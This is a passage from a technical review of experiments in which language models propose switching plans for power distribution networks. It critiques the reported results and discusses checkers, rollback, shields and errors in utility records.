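where C is the penalty, p(reply) is the probability that the model produces a given reply, and E is the average over replies sampled from the model. C can be any number, because the gradient now acts on the probability and not on the count. In practice, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the training makes the better ones more likely. *A Physics-guided Fine-tuned LLM-based Framework for Customized Power Distribution System Feeder Generation* (2026) uses a method of this type to train a model that invents artificial feeders, with structural correctness as part of the score.

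A model can also be trained on pairs of its own switching plans. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, a program samples several plans from the model, runs a power flow on each and scores the voltages. Training then raises the probability of the better plan in each pair relative to the worse one.

Christou and colleagues describe neither method. They write that they added the counts to the loss and performed gradient descent, though their released code may do more. If the counts had no gradient, something else must have caused the fall from 331 to 208 improper outputs. They do not state whether the two versions had the same amount of training, and they mention no repeated runs. Training for longer produced the larger proportional improvement, from 208 to 24.

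### Results on familiar and unfamiliar networks

The paper's appendix gives results for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 after 10, 20 and 30 epochs, with 500 test cases for each network. A network in one piece has zero extra parts.

| Network | Improper outputs out of 500 (10 / 20 / 30 epochs) | Average extra disconnected parts (10 / 20 / 30 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 31 / 3 / 26 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
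| 69 buses | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.04 |
| 84 buses | 13 / 0 / 4 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.06 |
| Mixture of these three | 14 / 11 / 21 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 37 buses, unseen | 79 / 5 / 213 | 0.05 / 0.19 / 0.14 |
| 136 buses, unseen | 414 / 456 / 174 | 2.50 / 4.18 / 5.65 |

The abstract reports less than 5% improper outputs on networks the model had seen. The rate for the mixture was below 5% at every stage, but the rates for all three individual networks were below 5% only at the 20-epoch stage. The rate was 6.2% on the 33-bus network after 10 epochs and 12% on the 69-bus network after 30.

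The abstract also says that the model produced no loops or disconnected parts on any dataset. The appendix lists the average number of loops as zero everywhere, but it rounds to whole numbers, so an average of 0.4 would also appear as 0. The claim about disconnected parts is wrong, because ten of the 18 averages are above zero, and those for the 136-bus network are far above it.

The paper describes the 37-bus result after 20 epochs as similar to the results on seen networks. Only 5 of the 500 replies were improper, but the replies averaged 0.19 extra parts each. If each reply with extra parts had exactly one, nearly one reply in five would have left customers without power. A program that only tested whether it could read the list would have accepted these replies.

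On the 136-bus network, the model's average reply after 30 epochs opened five or six lines too many. By the loop formula, a network with no loops has a number of closed lines equal to the number of buses minus the number of parts. The average reply had 6.65 parts, so it had about 129 closed lines, but a tree needs 135.

No loops appeared alongside the many dead parts, which is odd because a model that opens the right number of lines but picks a wrong one will often leave both a dead part and a loop, as in the bus 14 example. Either the model nearly always erred by opening too many lines, or the loop counter missed some loops, which could happen if the program treated each line as running in one direction only.

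The paper does not say whether the averages include improper outputs, but they probably don't. The parser returns an empty list when it cannot find the open lines, and an empty list would mean every line is closed. On the 136-bus network this would leave 21 loops, so hundreds of such replies would have shown up in the loop column.

The model gave 44 readable replies out of 500 after 20 epochs and 326 after 30. If the averages cover only the readable replies, those replies had an average of 4.18 extra parts after 20 epochs and 5.65 after 30. Averaging over all 500 replies would imply about 47 extra parts in each of the 44 readable ones, which is hard to believe. It therefore seems that after the last ten epochs the model gave readable replies more often, but with worse configurations. Christou and colleagues treat the drop in improper outputs as evidence that the model can generalize to larger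 networks. The averages also don't show how many of the 326 readable replies were valid trees, which matters more to a utility.

More training did not help consistently. The 20-epoch version was best on the 37-bus network, and the paper suggests that the 30-epoch version had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely to cope with this network. But on the larger network, 456 of the 20-epoch version's 500 outputs were improper.

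Another column in the appendix is supposed to show how many of the model's open lines differ from the algorithm's choice. The values are 5 for the 33-bus and 69-bus networks, 13 for the 84-bus network and 21 for the 136-bus network, and they are the same after 10, 20 and 30 epochs. They also equal the number of lines that must be open in the standard version of each network.

Taken literally, this would mean that the model never chose a correct line. It seems more likely that the comparison was faulty, for example because the program compared text with numbers and found no matches, or that the column reports something else. Either way, the column provides no evidence that the model's configurations were close to the best available.

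### Predicted voltages and losses

The model's predicted voltages and losses can look convincing. The paper prints a 33-bus reply with the same five open lines as the valid tree in the previous section. The voltages in the reply fall along every path from the substation, as they should on a feeder without generators. The lowest is 0.9754 per unit at bus 32, which also has the lowest voltage in the power flow calculation.

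The model simply wrote what usually follows a prompt like this one in its training data. The paper reports an average voltage error close to zero, but this is easy to achieve because all 33 voltages in the sample reply are between 0.975 and 1. Writing 0.985 for every bus would give an average error of only about 0.005. A low average error can also hide a bus whose voltage is below the limit.

The loads in this example were also light. At the feeder's standard load, the voltage at bus 32 would be below the North American minimum. If the other test cases were like the printed one, the experiment hardly tested the model at voltages where an error would matter.

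It is also unclear whether the model's inputs included impedances. The main text lists line impedances, but according to the appendix, the researchers left out what it calls node impedances to shorten the prompts, because they considered them of little importance for choosing the configuration. Without impedances, nobody could calculate the exact losses of an unfamiliar network, and a model could only guess them from similar cases.

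Under one of the prompt rules, the model should keep the existing configuration if it predicts that a new one would increase losses, so a wrong prediction can change which switches it proposes to operate. A checker should therefore run its power flow on both configurations and compare the losses.

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends a similar rule for the whole field. A system should report a number only if a trusted tool has computed it and the result has passed a check. Otherwise, it should report the failure and give no number. In one of the tutorial's experiments, newer models predicted a wind turbine's output directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error over three hours ranged from 167 to 1,105 kilowatts depending on the prompt, for a turbine that produces at most about 1,500 kilowatts. Wind forecasting is a different problem from writing configurations,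 but the result shows how much the numbers a model writes directly can depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Running time

Christou and colleagues say that their model typically needs about 40 seconds per answer. On the 136-bus network it needed 216 seconds, and versions that gave many improper outputs there took up to 887. They correctly place the model in the middle of the range for conventional methods, but that range is wide. The conventional methods they cite took 0.14 to 647 seconds on the 33-bus network and 39 to 1,009 seconds on the 136-bus network. The times also come from different computers.

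The paper argues that the extra outputs justify the slightly longer running time, but these are mainly the predicted voltages, which a checker ought to discard. A language model writes one token at a time, so its running time grows with the length of the reply. On the 33-bus network, the reply contains five open lines and 33 voltages. Asking only for the open lines would probably make the model several times faster, and a power flow program could calculate the voltages almost immediately.

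Some of the model's settings also look unsuited to the task. Its words were chosen partly at random, so the same request could produce different configurations. It also had a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse text that has already appeared. This is useful for prose, but a list of bus numbers and similar voltages has to reuse the same text.

The paper reports several other limitations. During training, the model learned to reproduce the instructions as well as the answer, which took some of the training away from the actual task. The experiments used only standard test feeders, with the load balanced across the three phases. They also used less re-prompting than planned because the replies were so hard to parse.

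### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a current model. Later studies use a different kind of network, have the model complete smaller steps, or give it tools, so none shows how often a model from late 2026 would write an unsafe configuration for a distribution feeder.

In the closest experiment, from *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, GPT-4.1-mini wrote complete switching plans for a 118-bus transmission network. Some lines had been deliberately shut down to prevent wildfires, and the model could open up to three more. The power flow failed to converge for half of the model's plans before fine-tuning, and for less than 10% after fine-tuning on a solver's answers. A small conventional neural network trained on the same examples failed least often, although it occasionally chose very costly plans. The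 model never had to keep the network radial, which is the main difficulty of distribution switching.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary had language models propose one switching action at a time. They tested five open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, without training them on the task. The models proposed between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe actions per restoration episode, and Llama was in the middle at 0.18. Each model matched the best plan found in at least half of its episodes, but in the worst 5% its results were little or no better than doing nothing.

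The study also found that a longer prompt does not always help. When the researchers removed the explanation of the procedure and kept only the required format, the smallest model's regret rose by 0.67 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Llama's fell by 0.05. The prompt rules that helped Llama 2 in 2025 may therefore be useless or harmful for another model, so a utility would have to test them again whenever it changed models.

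Stronger models have done better. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) gave command-line agents 41 types of engineering problem, including service restoration and switching, and had a program recalculate the relevant quantities in each answer. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum, while a smaller open model did worse. However, the problems were compact, many of the checks used simplified equations, and none used a full power system simulator.

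Trashchenkov also inspected the tasks that every agent failed, since such failures can mean that the test is wrong, and found a bug in one of the evaluation programs. The same check might have caught the strange column in the LLM4DistReconfig tables.

The newest models still make some of the same basic mistakes. *RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 cases in which the power flow for a transmission network did not converge and the model had to find corrective actions. Some of the failures came from badly formatted answers and invalid actions. A current model would very probably write far fewer unreadable lists than Llama 3.1 did, but a checker still has to test for them.

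Some researchers have stopped asking the model for a complete configuration. Yuzhang Lin co-wrote both the LLM4DistReconfig paper and the paper by Warrier and colleagues, whose restoration system uses a separate program to set the switches. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) still lets the model plan the switching, including on the 69-bus feeder, but runs each plan on a copy of the network first and undoes it if it causes new problems.

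## Experiments in which a program restricts or tests the proposal

A program can limit a language model to a list of permitted actions or a strict format. It can also test the model's answer on a simulated copy of the network before releasing it. Researchers have tried both, often together. Their experiments mostly measure how good the resulting plans are, and only some compare the model with a conventional program that gets the same help.

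### Choosing from a prepared list

LARA, the storm restoration system of Warrier and colleagues, gives the language model very little opportunity to make errors because it only assigns repair crews and mobile generators. Each customer bus has a load and a priority weight from 1 to 10. The system tries to maximize the sum of load times weight over all powered buses and all time steps.

At each decision, the simulator sets the switches first. For every open switch that can close without creating a loop, it calculates how much weighted load closing it would restore. It closes the switch that would restore the most, recalculates, and repeats until closing another switch would restore no more load. It then makes one table of the travel time, repair time and estimated benefit for each pairing of a crew with a fault, and another of the groups of customers that each mobile generator could supply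 within its power rating.

The model reads these tables and replies with a plan made up of their entries, such as sending crew 1 to fault 2. The system collects three plans, simulates each one until a crew or generator becomes idle, and carries out the highest-scoring plan.

Warrier and colleagues report zero constraint violations. The simulator offers only actions that satisfy its rules and checks every entry in the reply against the tables, so even a model that picked entries at random would produce none. The rules cover loops, travel times, and the generators' power and energy, but not voltages or line capacities, so a plan with no violations could still overload the feeder that supplies the restored customers.

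The researchers leave these limits to future work and expect them to be easy to add. That seems right for the generator table, but the greedy switching rule would no longer work as well. Suppose a neighbouring feeder has 3 megawatts to spare, and three tie switches could each restore one neighbourhood, with loads of 2, 1.5 and 1.5 megawatts and equal priority. The rule closes the switch for the 2-megawatt neighbourhood first, which leaves too little capacity for either of the others. Closing the other two switches instead would have restored 3 megawatts.

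The experiments used 50 random scenarios on a 13-bus feeder and 10 on the 33-bus feeder. Scores are relative to an exact solver, which the researchers stopped after an hour.

| Method | Score, 13 buses | Time per decision, 13 buses | Score, 33 buses | Time per decision, 33 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 5 s | 100% | 58.8 min |
| LARA with Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 5.2 s | 113.0% | 18.1 s |
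| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 0.5 s | 75.2% | 0.5 s |
| Nearest-first rule | 58.2% | under 1 s | 15.0% | under 1 s |

On the smaller feeder, there is no reason to prefer the language model. The solver always found the optimum, in about the same time as LARA. It also restored all customers in an average of 4.4 five-minute steps, compared with 8.3 for LARA. Warrier and colleagues attribute LARA's slower restoration to its restoring important customers first, but the solver also did better on the priority-weighted score.

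LARA could score 113% on the larger feeder without beating the optimum, because the solver reached the optimum in only one of the ten scenarios. In the other nine, the score compares LARA with a solution short of the optimum. The score is also an average of ten ratios, so one high ratio can raise it substantially. For example, nine scenarios at 100% and one at 230% would give 113%. The paper does not report how much the ratios vary.

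The result also depends on the model and the number of plans. On the same ten scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 103% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. Llama scored 104% with one plan per decision and 113% with three, so much of its lead came from comparing plans in simulation. A program could also draw plans at random from the same tables and simulate them, but the paper does not test this. The paper's nearest-first rule does not use the benefit estimates available to the model.

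Chowdhury and Li come closer to a fair comparison. Their program ranks the available actions by the load they would restore, the further load that could then be restored, and whether the load is critical. GPT-5.4 combines the highest-ranked actions into four to six plans of three to six actions each. The program tests every plan on a copy of the network, and the model uses the results to choose one. The system then carries out only the first action of that plan and repeats the process, because that action changes which actions are possible next.

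One alternative they tested was Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional method that tries many sequences of actions in simulation and spends more trials on the promising ones. They used 25 test scenarios on each of three networks, with a limit of either 10 or 15 actions. The full system restored more weighted load than the tree search in all six combinations of network and limit, by 3% to 7% in five and 31% in the other.

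The researchers also tested a simpler version of the system that did all the reasoning in one call to GPT-5.4 per step, with the same shortlist and simulation. It did worse than the tree search in all six settings. The model therefore helped only when the work was split across several calls. The full system took 9 to 48 minutes per scenario, or roughly two minutes per action, and cost about 42 cents. The paper gives no running time for the tree search.

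GPT-5.4 returned no unreadable replies on the 118-bus network, so the fallback, which picks a plan by a fixed formula, never had to replace one.

However, the list may include actions that create loops. It contains every open tie, and the paper mentions no test for loops. The later checks cover only convergence, voltages and line loading, and a loop often improves the voltages, so an action that creates one could pass them all. A utility that used this design would need to add the graph search to the program that writes the list.

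### A fixed grammar and staged checks

A prepared list works only if it is short. It would not suit the wildfire shutdowns in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, where Chehade and Zhu's model may open up to three more of a transmission network's 186 lines. There are about a million ways to choose those lines, too many to put in a prompt. Because power in a meshed network divides among parallel paths, opening a line on one path can relieve an overloaded line on another.

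The researchers instead give the model a small grammar, a strict set of rules for writing a plan. It has one entry for opening a numbered line, another that also names the line's corridor (a group of nearby lines), and a third for "do nothing". The training examples list the entries in a fixed order, so each plan has one standard written form. This avoids the problem Christou and colleagues' parser could have had if line 10–11 was written as 11–10. The model learns the grammar through fine-tuning and can still break it, so a program has to check every reply.

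The checks run in order of increasing computation. The program first reads the plan and confirms that it lists no more than three lines and that none of them is already shut down. The next check is a simplified power flow, known as DC power flow, which ignores voltages and losses. The last check, which is optional, is the full power flow. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off in industrial plants. Structural checks are quick and always give the same answer, but they cannot detect that a cooling system is already at its limit. A simulation can, but even a short one takes up most of the time in each round.

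The failures in the previous section show why the full power flow calculation should be required. Even after fine-tuning, the language model produced some plans for which the calculation did not converge, meaning that the calculation found no workable operating point. The training answers came from a solver that used the simplified equations, so a plan could match the solver's answer exactly and still fail the full calculation.

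The failure rates were 50% for the untrained model, 6.7% for the fine-tuned one and 3.3% for the small conventional neural network. These percentages are consistent with 15, two and one failures in a test set of 30 scenarios. If the set was that size, the only evidence that the small network is safer than the fine-tuned model is a difference of one scenario. Still, the experiment gives no sign that a language model is safer than a much smaller program on a fixed task with fixed inputs.

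Chehade and Zhu's further training on pairs of plans left the failure rate at 6.7% but improved the typical voltage score. With the settings they used, the score adds up every deviation from nominal voltage, including those within the limits. A network with all 118 buses at 0.995 per unit scores 0.59, and one with a single bus at 0.90 and the rest at exactly 1 scores 0.10. Lower is better, so the network with the serious violation gets the better score. A checker should test each bus against its limit and use a total like this only to rank the plans that pass.

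### Choosing the best of several plans

The same paper proposes best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N plans for the same situation. The program discards those that fail a check and picks the best of the rest by cost, voltage score or a weighted sum of the two. If none passes, the program does nothing. The paper reports no results for best-of-N selection, so its value has to be estimated from other evidence.

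If each plan failed independently half the time, five plans would all fail in only about 3% of cases. But failures may not be independent. The untrained model might fail every time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. Its failure rate would still be 50%, but more attempts would not reduce the share of scenarios in which every plan fails.

LARA reports that going from three plans to five on the 33-bus feeder brought no improvement, because the model kept proposing similar plans. Making the model's wording more random produced plans that were more varied but worse. At the highest randomness setting tested, the score fell from 113% to 100%.

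Choosing the cheapest of several plans can also magnify a weakness in the checker. Suppose 2% of plans are unsafe in a way that the checker misses and look cheaper because of it, for example by overloading a line whose limit nobody entered. Among ten independent plans, at least one has this flaw 18% of the time, and the program will choose it because it looks cheapest. Best-of-N is therefore best suited to a strict checker, where it mainly reduces how often the system ends up with no plan.

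### When doing nothing is unsafe

Chehade and Zhu's claim that doing nothing is a safe default is doubtful in their own setting, because the wildfire shutdowns may have left other lines overloaded. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if nobody acts, its protection disconnects it and its power shifts to the remaining lines.

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, measured how often a simulated 118-bus transmission network fails without intervention. No language model was involved. Each scenario lasted a week and included planned and unexpected outages. A line disconnected if it stayed overloaded for more than three five-minute steps, or immediately if it carried more than twice its rating. Without intervention, the network ran to the end in 152 of 764 scenarios. A controller that simulated most of its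 actions before taking them kept it running to the end in 706.

The study also shows how much testing proposals in simulation can matter. A published optimizer acting alone completed 70 scenarios, fewer than doing nothing. The controller tested the same optimizer's proposals in simulation first, and removing the optimizer lowered the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631. The benchmark is harsher than an ordinary week. Part of the controller's success came from exploiting the rule that selects targets for the simulated attacks, but the gap between 152 and 706 is far too large for that to explain.

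When no action looks better than waiting, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulates the next ten minutes without any action. It waits only if no line would exceed 120% of its rating. Otherwise it tries a set of fallback actions in simulation and takes the first one that keeps the network running.

A distribution checker could use a similar rule over a longer period. It would run power flows on the present configuration for the loads expected until the next decision, and allow waiting only if every one passes. The 120% limit would probably be too loose for a feeder that has to stay in the same configuration all evening. Some reasons for urgency do not appear in a power flow, such as a hospital whose backup generator has two hours of fuel left.

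If waiting fails the test, the system needs another option. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a system for industrial plants hands control to the plant's safety system if it has no safe plan in time. A feeder's protective relays would be a poor substitute for that safety system, because they protect equipment by disconnecting customers. A better last resort would be to alert the operator and use a short list of actions that engineers have approved in advance, such as switching off a particular low-priority load.

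*OperAItor* (2026), a study of language models in chemical plants, notes that refusing every command would also remove any chance of recovery. The checker's log should therefore show whether the system did nothing because the model recommended it or because every plan failed, since the operator sees the same switch positions in both cases.

### Trying a plan on a copy of the network

Grid-Agent, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the model more freedom and relies on a trial run to catch mistakes. It begins with a list of violations, which can be voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines or buses without supply. The model then writes a plan to remove these violations. It may operate switches, install and run batteries, or cut customers' demand, and is instructed to prefer these measures in that order.

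Another component checks that each command in the plan is well formed and won't make the power flow fail, then carries out the plan on a copy of the network. A validator then lists the violations again. If the plan has removed them without causing new ones, the system accepts it. If the plan has made no progress or made things worse, the system restores the copy to its earlier state (rollback), and the model tries again.

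Zhang and colleagues tested seven scenarios, five of them on distribution networks. Two of these used a small European test network published by the engineering association CIGRE, one with 14 simultaneous violations and the other with five buses cut off. The other three used the 69-bus feeder, two with 18 and 29 violations and one with 13 buses cut off. Four of the six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, succeeded 63% and 44% of the time. The fastest model took less than six seconds on average.

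These success rates do not measure switching alone, because the model could also add batteries at any location, up to a limit. Control room operators cannot install a battery during an emergency unless they have a mobile one nearby. Zhang and colleagues also write that Grid-Agent outperforms baseline approaches, but their experiments only compare the six language models with one another. They leave the comparison with an optimizer to future work.

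The paper credits the model with finding single switch operations that each removed many low voltages on the 69-bus feeder. But in a radial network that supplies every bus, opening a switch cuts off customers and closing one creates a loop. Closing a single switch can restore supply and leave the network radial only if part of the network is already dead. Loops are not among the three kinds of violation that Grid-Agent checks for, so the validator could have counted a closed loop as a success.

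Rollback guarantees improvement only by the validator's measure of progress, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the system only ever moves towards a better state. If the validator counts violations, it would treat replacing two slight undervoltages, at buses at 0.949 per unit, with one severe overload, on a line at 180% of its rating, as progress. If the system runs out of attempts, its published algorithm returns the copy as it stands, possibly with unresolved violations, so a separate final check has to decide whether that state can be used outside the simulation.

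Rollback is harmless in simulation, but on the real network, undoing a switch operation takes a second operation, and customers who lost power in between have already had an outage. Closing a switch onto a damaged line can also cause harm that no later step can reverse. The trial run therefore has to include every intermediate state, because rollback in the field can limit damage but cannot replace a check beforehand.

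### Repairs with and without a simulator

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* tried to measure how much of the benefit comes from the simulator. It tested GridDebugAgent, a system built on the older model GPT-4o, on 39 cases in networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses. Most of the cases had overloads, bad voltages or a power flow that did not converge. GridDebugAgent could adjust generators, cut load, switch lines and change voltage settings, and it could run a power flow after each action to check the result.

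GridDebugAgent fully repaired 17 of the 39 cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. The same model without a simulator repaired three cases and reduced the total to 475. For both setups, the researchers determined success by running a power flow on the final network, regardless of what the model reported.

The comparison favors the model with a simulator, because the model without one was allowed only one action and some of the 39 cases may have needed two or three. The result shows that repeated attempts, measurements and corrections combined work better than a single attempt without a simulator. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers could have given a simple search program the same actions and the same number of power-flow calculations.

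The repairs became less reliable as the networks grew. GridDebugAgent repaired eight of 13 cases on the smallest network, six on the middle one and three on the largest, which had 57 buses. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5, and some runs hit the limit of 50 rounds. Utilities' networks are typically much larger than these, although a newer model would probably do better.

A strict checker would have rejected the final result in the other 22 cases. Many of these partial repairs still removed violations, and during an emergency an operator might prefer 10 low voltages to 20. A checker could automatically approve only plans with no violations and show partial repairs to the operator, clearly marked, with every remaining violation listed.

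### When the model chooses the tests

GridDebugAgent chooses its own simulations. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models make such choices. Each model had to find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous line outages on a 39-bus transmission network. It could simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and report 20. The researchers separately simulated every pair and compared each model's report with the true worst 20.

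GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst pairs on average, with large differences between the eight versions of the network. Random choice found 8%. A simple rule, which simulates the pairs whose lines initially carry the most power, found 52%. GPT-5.5 could have used this rule, because one of its tools provided the ranking.

The smaller models failed in other ways. Mistral Nemo stopped after an average of 28 of its 80 allowed simulations. Command-R found some dangerous pairs but submitted a final report in only one of the eight runs. None of the language models tried to make the network safer, although they had a tool for adjusting the generators. A scripted program that used this tool reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

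Mylonas and colleagues warn that the benchmark uses simplified equations and leaves out voltages, so it is not a full security study. But the weakness it reveals would also affect a distribution checker, because someone or something has to choose which load levels to test and, on some networks, which further faults to consider. If the language model chooses, the dangerous case can go untested even when every simulation is correct. Mylonas and colleagues call the result a false-safe conclusion. An ordinary program should therefore produce the list of required tests, and the model should at most be able to add to it.

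### One mistake under each design

The faulty 33-bus proposal from earlier shows how the three designs differ. It opened line 13–14 instead of 7–8, which cut off bus 14 and left a loop.

The model could not have made this proposal if it had to choose from a suitable list prepared by a program. The program could list only single exchanges, each of which closes one tie and opens another line in its loop. In the normal configuration, the five loops contain 9, 6, 14, 20 and 10 other lines, so there are 59 possible exchanges if every line has a switch. Each leaves a radial network with every customer connected. Reaching the valid tree takes four exchanges, with a new list after each.

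Restricting the list of exchanges may make some good configurations unreachable. If the list excludes every exchange that gives a voltage below 0.95 per unit, it will probably be empty at standard load, because even the valid tree has voltages below that limit. The model then could not choose any of the many exchanges that would raise the lowest voltage.

A grammar that lists open lines accepts the faulty proposal as well-formed, so the checker has to catch the fault with the graph search. Chehade and Zhu's grammar, which only opens lines, would not work on a radial feeder, because opening any line there cuts someone off. A grammar of exchanges, each of which closes one line and opens another, would suit distribution networks much better. The checker would still have to confirm that each opened line belongs to the loop created by closing the other, but a plan that passed could not leave a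 loop or a part of the network without power.

A trial on a copy would show that bus 14 has no supply, and the model could then try again. The obvious repair, closing 13–14, restores supply to the bus but leaves the loop. A validator that checks for Grid-Agent's three kinds of violation would accept the result if the voltages and currents were within limits.

If all three designs ended with the same complete checker, they would release only plans that pass the same tests, but they would differ in how often they produce such a plan, how good it is and how long it takes. A prepared list wastes the fewest attempts but allows the fewest solutions. A trial on a copy allows the most solutions but depends most on the checker, because nothing else prevents the model's mistakes from reaching the network.

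### What the model adds to a solver

On a small feeder, there is little need for a language model to choose from a prepared list. Each power flow takes up to 28 milliseconds, so a program could test all 59 exchanges in under two seconds and take the best. A language model is easier to justify when there are too many combinations to search, as in LARA's storm scenarios, or when useful information arrives as text.

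Several systems use a solver without trying to improve on it. The smart-grid tutorial describes EVAgent, which schedules electric car charging by passing the problem to an optimizer. It reproduced the optimizer's results on all 20 test days, but took about 30 seconds, compared with less than one second for the optimizer alone. Its advantage is that the operator can type a request in ordinary language and then ask what would happen if two chargers failed.

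In *Grid-Orch*, a system for distribution studies, the model can reach the simulator only through 36 defined tools and cannot run its own code. For longer jobs, such as placing voltage-support equipment, it selects a fixed workflow, because the designers worried that a model arranging the steps itself might skip one or put them in the wrong order. The researchers say that studies which used to take hours of scripting now take under two minutes. The numerical results are identical to those of a hand-written script, so the system saves an engineer's time but does not produce better switch positions.

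The remaining argument for LARA is that operators can change a crew's speed, extend a repair or close a road during an outage, and LARA then rebuilds the affected tables. Warrier and colleagues present this as a major advantage over a solver but report no experiment on it. Once the program has turned a road closure into a longer travel time, a tree search or a solver can use the new number just as well. A more informative test would have a language model translate the reports for every method, then compare the model's plans with those of a conventional search given the same tables and the same five minutes.

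## Experiments that give the checker wrong data

In nearly all the experiments so far, the checker ran on an exact copy of the simulated network, but a utility's records and measurements contain errors. Suppose a line can safely carry 320 amperes but its recorded rating is 400. If a proposal would put 360 amperes on the line, the checker finds no violation and approves an overload. The checker has no bug, and more tests with the same records would not reveal the problem.

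The language model often works from the same records as the checker, so their agreement adds little assurance. Suppose the model makes an unsafe proposal in 10% of cases and the checker misses 3% of unsafe proposals. If these mistakes are independent, 0.3% of cases end in an unsafe approval. But if the records list too high a rating for a line, that error can cause both mistakes. The model moves load onto the line because the line appears to have spare capacity, and the checker approves the move for the same reason.

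### Errors in utility records

*Identifying Common Errors in Distribution System Models*, by Blakely, Reno and Peppanen, lists errors that utilities' network models often contain, including wrong switch positions, wrong phase labels for customers or whole branches, wrong regulator settings, wrong wire types and missing equipment. The researchers used smart-meter voltages and street photographs to look for examples on a feeder with about 1,000 customers in the northeastern United States. They found about 40 customers with meter data but no location in the records, and one recorded transformer that was actually two, on different phases.

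Wrong phase labels appear to be common. In *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, Blakely, Reno and Feng grouped customers whose voltages rise and fall together, as those of customers on the same phase tend to. The groups contradicted the utility's labels for about 9% of customers on one feeder and about 18% on each of two others. The utility had already put extra work into the first feeder's records. The other two feeders are more complex, so the method itself may have made more mistakes there. Street photographs confirmed some of the label errors, but nobody checked every customer in the field.

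A wrong phase label can hide an overload. Suppose a line is rated at 200 amperes per phase, and the network model predicts 180, 190 and 170 amperes on its three phases after a load transfer. If 30 amperes of the load recorded on the first phase are really on the second, the true currents are 150, 220 and 170 amperes. The second phase is overloaded, but the total is still 540 amperes, so measuring the total would not reveal the mistake.

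*Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in utility records to construction work, emergency repairs, late database updates and human mistakes. The study, done with a large US utility, covered three feeders with more than 8,000 smart meters. Most records were right, and the errors were concentrated in small areas. Errors can also make a checker too strict. One transformer rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes appeared to carry 16.6 because the records assigned the wrong customers to it.

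Their study covers the links between meters and transformers but not medium-voltage switches. Blakely, Reno and Peppanen list wrong switch positions as a common error but do not count them. To learn how often its own switch records are wrong, a utility would have to check a sample in the field. The records may well be least reliable just after a storm, when crews have made many temporary changes and operators most need switching proposals.

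Corrections to network data are slow. EPRI's *Grid Modeling in Distribution Planning and Operations* (2024), a white paper from an electricity research institute, cites a survey of 32 utilities in which 62.5% validated their network data manually and another 16% had no time or resources to correct bad data. It also describes a network model in which wrong connections at five transformer banks made the calculated fault currents too low. An engineer who relied on those currents could choose protection settings that let fuses melt during temporary faults. A checker that tests protection settings therefore needs accurate records too.

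### A simple checker guarding a complex controller

Engineers in other fields have long used a simple, verified program to guard against errors in a complex one. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, then checks that each item is at least as large as the one before. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

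Sha calls the version for physical systems the simplex architecture. It rejects any command that might make the system unstable and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 has a similar design, in which a sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range that an older, simpler controller could handle. But these systems have a weakness that the sorting example lacks, because a flight computer has to infer the state of the aircraft from its sensors, whereas the sorting check reads the list itself.

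In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the general form of a safety program that takes the current state of the system and a requested action, and returns either the same action or a safe replacement. It works the same way whether the request comes from a person or a neural network. In 2016 such a program pulled an F-16 out of a dive after the student pilot lost consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees come from a model of the system and become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

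In machine learning research, a "shield" is a program that blocks a learning system's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shielded system may break its safety rules if the graph in its model has a different structure from the real one. In a power network, one wrong switch position in the model is enough to make the structures differ.

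A shield can allow for some uncertainty about the true state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield that lists the safe actions for every possible true state. Their extended shield has only uncertain observations, so it calculates the probability that an action is on the list. For an action a, this is

φ(a) = Σ b(s) · χ(s, a), summed over all possible states s,

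where b(s) is the probability of state s, and χ(s, a) is 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 if it is not. Because the error rates of the observations come from limited data, several sets of probabilities are plausible. The shield allows the action only if φ(a) reaches a chosen threshold for all of them.

For example, suppose that closing a tie is safe only if another switch is open. The records show it as open, and judging from field checks, such records are right between 97% and 99.5% of the time. With a threshold of 99%, the shield blocks the closing, because the probability that the switch is open could be as low as 97%. A crew or a sensor could then confirm the switch position.

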